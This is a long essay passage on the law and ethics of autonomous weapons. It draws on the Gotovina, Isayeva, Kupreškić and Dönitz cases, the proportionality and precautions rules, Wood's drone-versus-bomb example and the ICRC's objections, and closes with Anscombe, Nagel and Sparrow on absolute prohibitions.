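The judges in the trial of Ante Gotovina had to say how far an ordinary shell may miss before the firing counts as indiscriminate, which neither Sarajevo case required. Gotovina was a Croatian general in Operation Storm, the offensive of August 1995 that retook most of the Serb-held territory. His artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac, and at least 20,000 civilians fled from them. In 2011 the trial judges convicted Gotovina and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years.

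The trial judges compared where shells had landed with the positions of military targets in each town. They treated every shell that fell within 200 metres of a target as lawful fire at that target, and every shell that fell further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. The appeal judgment sets out the evidence they had heard from three witnesses on accuracy (ICTY, 2012).

| Witness | Weapon | Error described |
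|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | 155-millimetre gun at 14.5 km | Up to 55 m in range and 5 m sideways from internal causes, plus 18–60 m for each external factor, such as wind or air temperature |
| Marko Rajčić, the Croatian army's artillery chief in the Split district | 130-millimetre gun at 26 km | About 15 m along the axis and 70–75 m in distance |
| Andrew Leslie, a senior UN officer in Knin | 130-millimetre guns and BM-21 rocket launchers | A first shot within 400 m of the target is acceptable |

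None of them mentioned 200 metres. The prosecution defended the figure on appeal as a generous maximum that favoured Gotovina, but the trial judges had not explained it that way. The appeal judges also found that Konings's figures did not fit the case well, because Croatian guns and rocket launchers had fired from 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres further away than the gun in his example, and he had said that errors grow with distance. The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because it was unclear which of Konings's factors he had considered, but they did not account for those factors in their own figure either. They had also applied the same figure to all four towns, although the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres and the rocket launchers were less accurate than the guns.

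The judges split three to two over what followed from the finding that the standard had no basis in the evidence, but the judgment records no dissent from the finding itself. The majority called the standard the cornerstone of the trial judges' analysis and held that without it, nobody could exclude the possibility that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar disagreed on both points.

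The remaining evidence was suggestive. Gotovina's order told the artillery to put the four towns "under artillery fire", and before the operation he had told a planning meeting that his forces could destroy Knin within hours. The majority thought that the order could have referred to military targets in the towns, and that his remark could have described what his forces were capable of. The prosecution said that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any known target. But Serb tanks and lorries had been moving through Knin, and the majority held that the trial judges should not have ruled out that the gunners were shooting at them. The majority acquitted both men.

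The defence's figures allow a rough check on the majority's reasoning. *Gotovina defence*, from the Croatian news site tportal, quotes the claim that only 5% of more than 1,205 projectiles landed beyond the 200-metre limit. If misses follow a bell curve, guns that land half their shells within about 96 metres of the target would produce that result, which is good accuracy at those distances. But on the same curve, only about one shell in 160,000 would land more than 400 metres away, and by the defence's own count 13 did. Ordinary scatter from accurate guns can't explain those 13. The crews may have been firing at moving vehicles, the rockets may have been far less accurate than the guns, or some crews may not have aimed at anything in particular. The 5% figure also depends on how accurately someone recorded where the shells fell.

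The appeal judges never said what the right distance would have been, so the next court to face the question has no figure to start from. In a footnote, they said they took no position on whether using weapons with particular error ranges would be lawful. Pocar objected that the majority had found an error of law without supplying the correct standard, and wrote that the judgment "contradicts any sense of justice". The majority could fairly answer that the prosecution had not provided the technical evidence needed to work out a limit.

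The 200-metre standard was a kind of baseline for comparing the shelling with what the same guns would have done if their crews had aimed at military targets. The usual comparative argument measures a weapon against an older or cruder one, whereas this standard measured it against the same weapon used properly. For an autonomous drone, this approach would mean comparing its strikes in a town with the errors it makes when its users direct it at lawful targets in similar conditions, regardless of how many people artillery would have killed there.

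### Unguided bombs on a Chechen village

In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights reached a clearer result against a state. The court hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, so it didn't have to establish any individual's guilt.

On 4 February 2000 Chechen fighters who had escaped from Grozny entered the village of Katyr-Yurt. Estimates of their number ranged from several hundred to 4,000. As many as 25,000 people were living there, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Abuyeva and Others v. Russia* (2010), a later case about the same attack. Russian forces attacked the village with artillery, rockets and heavy unguided aircraft bombs, which the court said could cause damage more than 1,000 metres away. In the afternoon, word spread that the army had opened a safe route out. Zara Isayeva's family squeezed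 into a minibus with about 20 other people. Aircraft bombed the road, killing her son, aged 23, and three nieces, aged 6, 13 and 15. The government counted 46 civilians killed across the village, and Isayeva said that more than 150 people had died.

The Russian commanders made an argument much like the comparative one. Major-General Yakov Nedobitko, who led the operation, told investigators he had planned it in steps. Search groups would deal with a few fighters, tanks would fire at specific points if there were more, and he would use artillery and aircraft against a very large group because his own losses would otherwise be too high. His superior, Major-General Vladimir Shamanov, said that holding back would have prolonged the campaign and led to "even higher civilian casualties". But most of Shamanov's explanation concerned Russian soldiers' lives and the authority of the state. He mentioned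 civilians last and did not estimate how many the bombing would save.

The judges accepted that Russia may have been justified in using lethal force, but found that it had violated the right to life. Bombing a populated area with these weapons, without first evacuating the civilians, did not show the caution they expected of a law-enforcement body. In Abuyeva, they said that even if the fighters had been holding the villagers hostage, "the primary aim of the operation should be to protect lives from unlawful violence" (as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria).

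The European Court of Human Rights asked whether the commanders had planned the operation with proper care for the villagers. It did not calculate whether an infantry assault would have killed more people or compare the bombs with other weapons, and Shamanov's prediction about a longer war could not make up for the lack of care. The court applied a law-enforcement standard, which was stricter than the one that usually applies in war, and took into account that Russia had not declared a state of emergency in Chechnya. A government that had declared one might have argued for the more permissive rules of international humanitarian law, although those rules also forbid indiscriminate bombing.

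### When the enemy does the same

A commander may also compare his conduct with the enemy's. Lawyers call this *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It resembles the comparative argument, except that the baseline is the enemy's behaviour.

In the Kupreškić case in January 2000, the ICTY rejected the argument that one side's crimes excuse the other's. Bosnian Croat forces had attacked the village of Ahmići on 16 April 1993, killing more than 100 Muslim inhabitants and burning their homes. Several defendants pointed to atrocities by Muslim forces against Croats. The judges replied that most obligations in humanitarian law are absolute and bind each side whether or not the other complies. This seems right, because the rules mostly protect people who did not break them, such as the children of Ahmići, who had no control over what Muslim soldiers did in other villages.

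Martić tried a related defence, that the rockets on Zagreb were a lawful reprisal. In a reprisal, one side breaks a rule to make the enemy stop breaking the law. This is lawful only if the leadership has first tried everything else and given a formal warning, and if the response is proportionate and ends as soon as the enemy complies. The ICTY found that even if Croatian forces had committed serious violations, Martić had met neither of the first two conditions, because peace talks continued until 3 May and nobody had given a formal warning. Additional Protocol I goes further and bans all reprisals against civilians.

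The most often cited exception is the case of Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War. At Nuremberg in 1946, the judges found that he had broken the rules of submarine warfare, partly because German submarines sank neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared. But his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had obtained written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirming that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. In May 1940, the British Admiralty had also ordered its forces to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway.

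Because of these facts, the judges did not base any part of Dönitz's sentence on his violations of the submarine rules. He received ten years for other crimes. Allied practice therefore affected the punishment without making the sinkings lawful. Kranzbühler had gone further, arguing that both navies had acted lawfully because their practice showed what the rules had come to mean.

That argument has some force where the content of a rule depends on what states do, as in customary law. If every major navy attacks without warning and no government objects, the old rule may be lapsing. The argument is much weaker where states have clearly stated a rule and keep affirming it while breaking it. Governments that shell cities almost always deny attacking civilians, which suggests they still accept the ban on doing so. A state that fielded an unreliable autonomous weapon could not make it lawful by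 pointing out that its enemy had one too. But if many states used similar weapons openly and few objected, a court might find it harder to say what the law required.

### Lawful attacks that add up

In Kupreškić, the judges also considered repeated attacks, which comparisons of single attacks leave out. An attack on a military target that harms civilians may fall in a grey area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful, without breaking the rules on precautions by itself. But the judges suggested that the cumulative effect of repeated attacks of this kind might violate international law, because the pattern could endanger civilians excessively. They relied on the Martens clause, an old treaty provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people when no specific rule does.

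The judges did not rely on this to convict anybody. The attackers at Ahmići had killed villagers deliberately, so the judges did not need a theory about doubtful attacks on military targets.

The best-known criticism came within months, from a committee that advised the ICTY's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. The committee counted about 500 civilians killed in roughly 10,500 strike sorties. It called the passage a progressive statement of the law but found its practical meaning unclear. It argued that lawful attacks cannot become a crime merely by being added together, and read the judges as proposing to weigh total civilian deaths against the goals of the campaign. The committee recommended that the prosecutor not open an investigation.

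The committee was right that lawful acts don't become criminal just because there are many of them. But the judges were discussing attacks whose lawfulness was in doubt, and a series of those can be evidence about each of them. Suppose a commander expects two civilian deaths from every drone strike, and the first ten strikes kill six each. By the eleventh, the commander ought to know that expecting two is no longer reasonable. This reasoning gives a firmer basis for judging attacks cumulatively, because it requires only an accurate record of earlier strikes, not a new rule. It would not show wrongdoing by an army whose estimates were accurate and which carried out thousands of strikes that were each acceptable. The committee's overall assessment might, though no court has convicted a commander on that basis.

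### Weapons indiscriminate by nature

All of these cases concern attacks that had already happened. Opponents of autonomous weapons often make the broader claim that some of these weapons are unlawful before anyone uses them.

Under the rule the International Court of Justice stated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The court presumably meant weapons that nobody can aim at a military target alone, since a literal reading would outlaw every rifle and shell. Judge Rosalyn Higgins described the test that way in her dissenting opinion and added that a weapon can pass it and still cause incidental harm.

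If one acceptable use is enough for a weapon to pass this test, very few weapons fail it. Britain told the court that a small nuclear weapon might be used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, and kill comparatively few civilians. The judges thought such weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules protecting civilians and soldiers, but did not rule out every use. If one acceptable use is enough, an autonomous weapon with some conceivable use at sea could not be indiscriminate by nature.

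The ICRC applies a stricter test, under which users must be able to comply with the law in all normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use. It considers the use of an autonomous weapon too unpredictable to pass this test "tantamount to blind firing". It takes the same view of some swarms, whose members can interact in ways that nobody programmed. Their commander might know only the probabilities of various outcomes, and the ICRC doubts that this is enough to direct the swarm or limit its effects.

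Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law imposes its duties on "belligerents, not their equipment". That is true, but whether belligerents have broken the law can still depend on the weapon, because Article 51(4) forbids people to attack with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICTY convicted Martić largely because his rockets could not be directed at such an objective.

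Wood makes a stronger argument with the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work inside, as cleaners and secretaries. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it identifies soldiers by their uniforms but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Critics object that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre. The drone makes no choices of its own, and its mistakes are foreseeable consequences of releasing it, like the blast of the bomb.

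Wood and the ICRC disagree about what counts as an attack. Wood holds that only people can attack, so the attack is the commander's decision to send the drone into the building, and the civilians it shoots are incidental losses. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes someone as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. On this view, the user must make sure before activation that every possible strike will be lawful. The commander can't treat harm to the cleaner with the mop as incidental to a strike on the building, because the drone's strike on the cleaner is itself an attack.

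Wood's account fits the way the law treats bombs, and it works reasonably well for his drone, whose error rate the commander knows. It works less well for a drone whose errors nobody has measured, because a commander who can't say whether it will shoot three civilians or thirty has no basis for calling those deaths incidental or for claiming that the bomb would be worse. Wood largely accepts this, since he says less predictable systems will have fewer lawful uses. He and the ICRC would still disagree about a drone that makes frequent but well-documented mistakes.

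A criminal court would then face the difficulty that defeated the prosecution in Gotovina. If prosecutors had to prove how often a drone confuses civilians with soldiers in a particular kind of street, an army that had never tested the drone there would be hard to convict. The ICRC, however, holds that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it is itself an indiscriminate attack. Under that position, an army could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew the error rate.

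## Proportionality and the duty to choose the less harmful weapon

A commander who knows how often a drone makes mistakes must still make two legal comparisons before using it. Under the proportionality rule, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and under the precautions duty, compare the attack with other feasible ways of gaining a similar advantage. The claim that a drone kills fewer civilians than a shell is relevant only to the precautions duty.

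Suppose a radar station is important enough to justify five civilian deaths but no more. Shelling it would kill 20 civilians, and a drone strike would kill eight. Both attacks would be unlawful, so the army couldn't defend the drone strike by arguing that shelling would have killed 12 more people. Now suppose the station justifies 25 deaths. Both attacks would satisfy the proportionality rule, but a commander who had the drone ready and shelled the station anyway would breach the precautions duty. The same shelling might have been lawful before the drone was available.

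Let D be the number of civilian deaths an attack will probably cause, and L the largest number that its military advantage can justify. The proportionality rule requires D ≤ L. The precautions duty also requires the attacker to choose the attack with the smallest D among feasible attacks that offer a similar advantage. Real cases also involve injuries and damaged buildings, and no treaty provides a method for calculating L.

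The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, lists questions that remain open even for people who accept the proportionality rule, such as which harms and gains to count, over what period and area, and how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. The review committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same weight to civilian lives, and proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". The trial judges in the Galić case later used a similar test, based on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position.

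Whether an attack is proportionate can depend on whether the commander counts the military advantage of that strike alone or of the wider attack it belongs to. On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, killing 16 people, and broadcasts resumed within hours. The committee thought that if the building was a lawful target, the death toll was high but not clearly disproportionate, partly because the strike was part of a wider attack on Yugoslavia's command network. Sixteen deaths are very hard to justify if the strike only interrupted television for a few hours, and easier to justify if it helped disable the country's military communications, although it is then unclear how much bombing this one building contributed.

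### Must an army use its most precise weapons?

According to the ICTY committee, bombers in the Second World War could at best be relied on to strike within five miles, two miles or one mile of a target, depending on the stage of the war. Commanders therefore had little opportunity to choose a more precise attack. By the 1990s American crews could put a guided bomb through a particular roof, and lawyers began to argue over whether armies that had such bombs were required to use them. Human Rights Watch thought they were for attacks in towns and cities, and Stuart Belt argued in the Naval Law Review in 2000 that a customary rule to that effect was emerging.

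In *Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage*, Lucas (2003), a US Air Force major, thought that such a rule was unlikely to form. Lucas argued that a weapon's availability depends on what an army needs to sustain a long operation, not just on what it could spare for a single raid. The committee on Yugoslavia had taken a similar view when discussing environmental damage. It said that a commander with a choice of weapons should pick the one most likely to avoid or minimise incidental damage, but may consider stocks, likely future needs, timing and the danger to friendly forces.

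Holding back guided bombs can protect civilians. Suppose an army has 100 of them and 200 targets. Half the targets are in open country, where guidance saves nobody, and half are in towns, where each guided bomb saves five lives. If a rule requires the army to use its best weapon every time, and it attacks the country targets first, it will use up its guided bombs there and 500 more people will die in the towns. But a commander can misuse this reasoning by always saving the guided bombs for a later attack that never comes.

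An army with plenty of guided bombs will rarely have a good excuse for dropping unguided ones in a city, so the precautions duty already gives Belt most of what he wanted. A separate rule would mainly matter when guided bombs were scarce, which is when commanders most need discretion. The duty requires only what is feasible, so a rich army must, oddly, be more careful than a poor one in the same street. The poor army must still obey the proportionality rule, and it may not fire into the street at all if it can't aim at a military objective there. The greater weakness is that neither the proportionality rule nor the precautions duty clearly obliges a government to buy guided weapons, so one that never buys them keeps more freedom to use cruder ones.

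Schmitt's *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005) states that interpretation of the law becomes "increasingly demanding for an attacker" as weapons become more precise. A comparison with an old weapon is therefore useful only for a limited time. An army may defend its first drones by comparing them with unguided shells, but once it has a reliable guided missile that would do the same job, the drones should be compared with that missile.

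A precise attack can still harm many civilians. In a paper on fighting in towns and cities, the ICRC (2020) warns that using a guided bomb may still be unlawful if its blast is large compared with the target. A crew can also aim accurately at the wrong building. During the war in Afghanistan that began in 2001, American aircraft twice bombed ICRC warehouses by mistake, and the weapons landed where the crews had aimed them.

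### Guided bombs over Yugoslavia

About a third of the bombs and missiles that NATO used against Yugoslavia were guided. NATO aircraft released 23,614 munitions, and the campaign killed roughly 500 civilians, or about one for every 47 munitions. This average is unrepresentative because the deaths were concentrated in a few attacks. Human Rights Watch identified 90 incidents in which civilians died, and 12 of them accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths.

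The ICTY committee reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't necessarily make them inadequate. That is a fair way to judge an air force's procedures for checking targets, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular crew should have held its fire.

In one of the worst failures involving guided weapons, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia on 12 April 1999 as a passenger train was crossing it. The first bomb cut a carriage in half. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit parts of the train that had slid forward. At least ten people died. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said the train had appeared on the screen less than a second before the first bomb hit. A German investigator, Ekkehard Wenz, calculated that the crew had longer, but the committee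 thought that even on his figures they probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

The committee considered the bridge a lawful target and found no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the second was reckless, but they recommended no investigation of that one either. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* argues that, on Clark's account, the pilot seems to have understood that the mission was to destroy the bridge no matter how many civilians died, which would violate both distinction and proportionality. It also notes that the cockpit video NATO showed reporters reportedly ran at three times its real speed, which made the train seem to arrive much faster.

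Amnesty's criticism of the second bomb is persuasive. By then the crew knew there was a train on the bridge, and the duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm will be excessive. The less harmful option was to come back later, since a more precise bomb would not have helped. The committee would have had to ask what NATO stood to lose by leaving the bridge standing for another hour or day.

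The committee also left out a comparison in its general discussion of cluster bombs. On 7 May, cluster bombs meant for an airfield fell on the city of Niš, in an attack that killed 13 people and injured 60. The committee noted that no treaty banned these weapons and that NATO had not used them to terrorise a city, as Martić had used the Orkan in Zagreb. But it didn't ask whether NATO had other weapons that could have done the same job with less risk. If NATO did, the precautions duty could have made some uses of cluster bombs unlawful even without a ban.

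### Less harmful means against the target

The precautions duty protects civilians near the target but not the person the army is trying to kill. In December 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court extended some protection to the target as well, in a case that the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and a Palestinian group had brought against the army's policy of targeted killings. The court treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. It held that the army may kill such a person only "on the condition that there is no less harmful means".

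In practice the less harmful means was usually arrest. If soldiers could capture a suspect for trial, they had to do so. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous for the soldiers, and thought it most practical in territory the army controls. Any harm to bystanders also had to be proportionate. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, gave the example of a sniper firing from a porch. Shooting back could be proportionate even if it killed a neighbour, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents would not be. The court said that the legality of each killing depended on its circumstances, so it neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole.

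Other countries may not accept the requirement to capture instead of kill, because the court based it partly on Israel's own law. The ICRC proposed a similar limit in 2009, and W. Hays Parks, the American lawyer who had defended blinding lasers, attacked it as legally incorrect. The judgment also concerned civilians who join the fighting, not uniformed soldiers. But where the requirement applies, an armed drone has to be compared with capture as well as with other weapons. Because a drone can't arrest anyone, showing that it would kill fewer bystanders than a bomb doesn't justify using it if soldiers could have captured the suspect safely.

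Less harmful means sometimes fail. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-tonne bomb on the home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. When several Hamas leaders met in a house in Gaza in September 2003, Israel used a bomb about a quarter of that size to limit civilian deaths. It wrecked the upper floor, but the leaders were downstairs and escaped. The smaller bomb was less harmful but didn't offer the same military advantage, and commanders can't always know in advance how much advantage they will lose by choosing a milder weapon.

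### Why Wood thinks the drone may be obligatory

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood gives an example that involves both legal comparisons. An attacker must choose between a guided bomb that would kill all five to ten civilians inside an enemy command centre and an armed drone that would mistakenly shoot three to five of them. Wood assumes, for illustration, that destroying the centre would justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

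The bomb would also pose a small risk to the few dozen people who work in the office building next door during the day. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability but carried weapons with only medium reliability, so it confuses mops with rifles.

The bomb satisfies the proportionality rule, because ten deaths are fewer than 20. Wood argues that the drone must satisfy it too, since any civilians it killed would have died in the bombing anyway. Article 57 requires attackers to choose the means that minimises civilian harm, so if a commander has both weapons, Wood writes, "it would be illegal to opt for the more destructive alternative". He allows an exception if the army has a pressing need to keep the drone intact for another mission.

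Wood's argument is much stronger than the claim that a new weapon is no worse than an old one. He first shows that the bomb would be lawful, so his baseline isn't an unlawful attack, and then that the drone would do less harm. But the duty to take precautions can require the drone only if using it is lawful, and his example depends on several assumptions that would often be false.

### Changing the example

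The drone in Wood's example leaves nobody worse off than the bomb would, but only because the bomb would kill everyone in the building and the drone stays inside. The result would be different if the bomb would destroy only the east wing, where six of the ten civilians work, while the drone would search both wings and shoot four civilians. If the drone's mistakes were spread evenly among the ten, one or two of the dead would be from the west wing, whom the bomb would have spared. The drone would still kill fewer people, which is what matters under the precautions duty, but the commander could no longer tell every victim's family that the bomb would have killed their relative too.

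The number of civilians inside matters even more. On Wood's figures, the drone shoots three of five civilians or five of ten, which is 50% to 60%. If that proportion stays the same in a busier building, the results are as follows.

| Civilians inside | Deaths from the bomb | Deaths from the drone | Lawful options, if the limit is 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | The drone, because the precautions duty rules out the bomb |
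| 10 | 10 | 5 | The drone, for the same reason |
| 30 | 30 | 15–18 | The drone, because the proportionality rule forbids the bomb |
| 50 | 50 | 25–30 | Neither |

With 30 civilians inside, the commander can't lawfully drop the bomb. An army without the drone would have to leave the centre alone, at least until fewer civilians were there, and would kill nobody. An army with the drone may attack, killing 15 to 18 civilians. The drone therefore adds 15 to 18 deaths compared with what a law-abiding army would otherwise have done. It would be misleading to say that the drone saves 12 to 15 lives, because that compares it with a bombing the law forbids.

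The attack is still lawful if the centre really justifies 20 deaths, since it kills 18. But the commander has to justify those deaths by the importance of the target, and can no longer point to the bomb to help justify them. With the more selective weapon, the army may attack buildings with up to 33 or even 40 civilians inside, where the limit used to be 20. If headquarters are often that crowded, total civilian deaths could rise even though the army obeys the law every time.

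The limit might also be lower for the drone than for the bomb. A bomb kills the staff and destroys their radios, computers and maps. A drone with a gun may leave most of the equipment working, and replacement officers could be using it the next day. If that halved the military advantage and the limit fell to ten deaths, the drone would still be within the limit with five to ten civilians inside, but not with 30. Even in Wood's original case, a commander could then argue that the drone doesn't do the same job as the bomb, so the precautions duty might not require it.

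The example also leaves out options that would spare more people. The drone identifies soldiers by their combat dress, but it shoots the cleaners because it also looks for weapons. If its operators could switch off the weapon recognition, it would still kill every soldier in uniform and far fewer civilians. The duty to take precautions would then require them to switch it off. Wood recommends similar caution for wars in which fighters wear no uniform, with a conservative program that would treat people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting.

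Attacking at another time might also reduce civilian deaths. The office next door is busy only during working hours, and many of the cleaners and secretaries may go home at night. A bomb at three in the morning could kill fewer civilians than a drone at noon. The duty to take precautions covers methods as well as weapons, so the commander has to consider timing before choosing between the bomb and the drone.

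Nobody can surrender to a falling bomb, but a drone that moves from room to room will meet soldiers who have dropped their weapons and raised their hands. The law forbids attacking them, so the drone would have to recognise surrender before it could be compared with the bomb. Wood believes that machines can recognise such gestures, and he accepts that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful. Yet he expects this drone to kill every soldier inside and doesn't mention any ability to recognise surrender. The ICRC warns that using weapons without that ability, particularly in large numbers, may break the rule against fighting on the basis that nobody will survive.

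### Shooting a cleaner by mistake

The proportionality rule covers only incidental harm to civilians. If shooting the cleaner with the mop counts as an attack directed at a civilian, the limit of 20 deaths is irrelevant.

Soldiers sometimes shoot civilians they mistake for fighters. The law judges them on the information reasonably available when they fired, so an honest and reasonable mistake isn't a violation. But the commander in Wood's example knows beforehand that the drone will make three to five such mistakes. He is more like an officer who sends a soldier into the building knowing that the soldier shoots anyone holding a long stick. Most people would say that the officer should send somebody else, and that calling the dead cleaners incidental losses misses what was wrong with sending that soldier.

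Wood would answer that this comparison treats the drone as a person, when it makes no choices of its own. He also points out that a bomb is even less able to tell a cleaner from an officer. He says some scholars, and the International Criminal Court as he reads it, would say the bomb also violates distinction, since the attacker knows it can't destroy the centre without killing the civilians. Wood rejects this view because it would reward armies for putting hostages in their headquarters.

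That is a good reason to reject the objection to the bomb, but it doesn't settle the case of the drone. Although an army can't be expected to abandon every target with civilians inside, it can be expected to verify whom its weapons shoot, as far as feasible. The precautions duty requires this separately from minimising harm. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A drone that fires when its software has calculated only a moderate probability that a mop is a rifle seems to do the opposite. The bomb doesn't raise this difficulty, because its user classifies the building and doesn't have to classify each person inside.

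### The lawfulness of every possible strike

The ICRC sets a stricter requirement that every possible strike be lawful, judged at activation. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and, with an autonomous weapon, can make them only beforehand. The requirement covers the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and the user must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The rules on landmines offer some precedent, since several apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

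The ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack, but this needn't make the use of Wood's drone disproportionate. The ICRC allows commanders to consider several strikes together if they serve to destroy a single composite objective, such as an air-defence system with many radars. Shooting the staff of one command centre seems to fit that description, so the commander could count the value of the whole centre.

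The main obstacle to using Wood's drone is the rule of distinction. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By the same reasoning, nobody may activate Wood's drone in a building where cleaners and secretaries will predictably trigger it. Knowing the drone's error rate weakens the commander's defense, because the commander then knows that some of the strikes will hit civilians.

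Wood would probably reply that the commander's attack is the only one, and that the mistaken shootings are incidental to it. He relies on Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence", and argues that only an agent can act. On his view, the drone's behaviour after deployment resembles the flight of a shell, which may drift off course but makes no decisions.

The ICRC agrees that a human always makes the decision to attack. It disagrees about how many attacks one decision can start, and the treaty's definition doesn't settle that. SIPRI describes a deeper disagreement that helps to explain the dispute. Some governments and experts think IHL regulates only the effects of military action, so an army may use any combination of people and machines whose effects are lawful. Others think it also requires humans to make certain judgements. Wood's case for the drone is much easier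 to make if only effects matter, since nobody disputes that the drone would kill fewer people.

Taken literally, the ICRC's standard would rule out almost any autonomous weapon that might meet a civilian. If a drone makes 50 strikes, each with an independent 1% chance of hitting a civilian by mistake, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 0.1% error rate, it is about 95%. A platoon leader can't promise a perfect record either, so the ICRC must accept some risk of error. Its proposed treaty rule asks only that the user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack won't be indiscriminate, and gives no figure for how small the risk has to be. But the ICRC has a reason to demand more of the drone's user than of the platoon leader, because each of the leader's soldiers has a legal duty to look again before firing, while nobody has that duty for the drone's strikes once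 it is activated.

Human supervision might resolve much of this disagreement. The ICRC argues that an army can't use its choice of an autonomous weapon to excuse skipping precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon, and that the duty to take precautions may therefore require a weapon that lets a person intervene. If an operator could watch the drone's camera and approve each shot, most of the cleaners would probably live. Wood's own reasoning would then require the commander to use the supervised drone instead of the autonomous one.

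Supervision won't always be feasible. The enemy may jam the radio link, or the signal may not reach the inner rooms. The centre may also be as crowded at night as by day, and the drone's settings may be fixed. A commander who followed the ICRC's standard would then have to choose between the bomb and no attack. If he chose the bomb, which both legal comparisons would now permit, he would kill two to five more civilians than Wood's drone would. Wood's argument is strongest in that situation, provided the drone can recognise surrender and the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb.

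## The objection that some killing is wrong however few die

Wood would send the drone into the command centre because it would probably kill fewer civilians than the bomb. Absolutists hold that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve, so they may still think the drone strike is wrong even if fewer people die.

### Anscombe on Hiroshima

In 1956 the University of Oxford gave former US president Harry Truman an honorary degree. Elizabeth Anscombe, a philosopher there, opposed it because Truman had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) argues that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is "always murder".

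Truman's defenders compared the bombings with an invasion of Japan, which would probably have killed more people. Anscombe agrees that the bombs probably saved a huge number of lives, "given the conditions", but she denies that this could excuse murder. She adds that the Allies helped create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender even though they knew that Japan had tried to negotiate. The Allies had therefore partly chosen the baseline that was used to defend the bombings, which should trouble even someone who only counts lives.

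Anscombe's prohibition covers only the killing of the "innocent", by which she means people who are neither fighting nor supplying the means to fight. In her view, an army may attack conscripts, even while they are asleep, but not after they surrender. Bombing a munitions factory as carefully as possible is not necessarily murder, even if the attackers know that some civilians will die, but "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities" makes it murder. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes a later essay in which she again rules out killing the innocent "for any purpose, however good".

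This principle forbids an army to terrorise a city, whether with drones or artillery. It doesn't forbid using a drone against soldiers. It can also permit using a drone that sometimes shoots a cleaner by mistake, if those shootings count as side effects and the commander has taken proper care. An army that never measured the drone's error rate could hardly claim to have taken that care. Anyone who thinks that killing by machine is always wrong therefore needs a further reason that applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians.

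### What attackers owe the people they kill

Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, offers a possible reason. Nagel argues that some restrictions on warfare have a moral basis beyond their usefulness. Utilitarians judge acts by the total good and harm that result, while absolutists care most about what one person does to another. Nagel thinks even hostile acts must treat the victim as a person and respond to something about that person, such as the threat a machine-gunner poses.

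One way to apply this is to ask whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A rescuer can explain to someone left behind in a fire that there were others to save. But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. Nagel also objects to using weapons meant to maim or disfigure soldiers, because they go beyond stopping the soldier and attack the human being.

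*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) applies Nagel's idea to autonomous weapons. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, first rejects Arkin's use of ordinary soldiers as the baseline. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no excuse that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that the proper standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is perfection. Outperforming human soldiers would be enough only if the number of dead were all that mattered.

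Sparrow also considers an argument from consent. One author reported that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were more destructive. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not meaningfully consented to either. Their preference still shows which threat they think is worse, but this is evidence about harm rather than consent.

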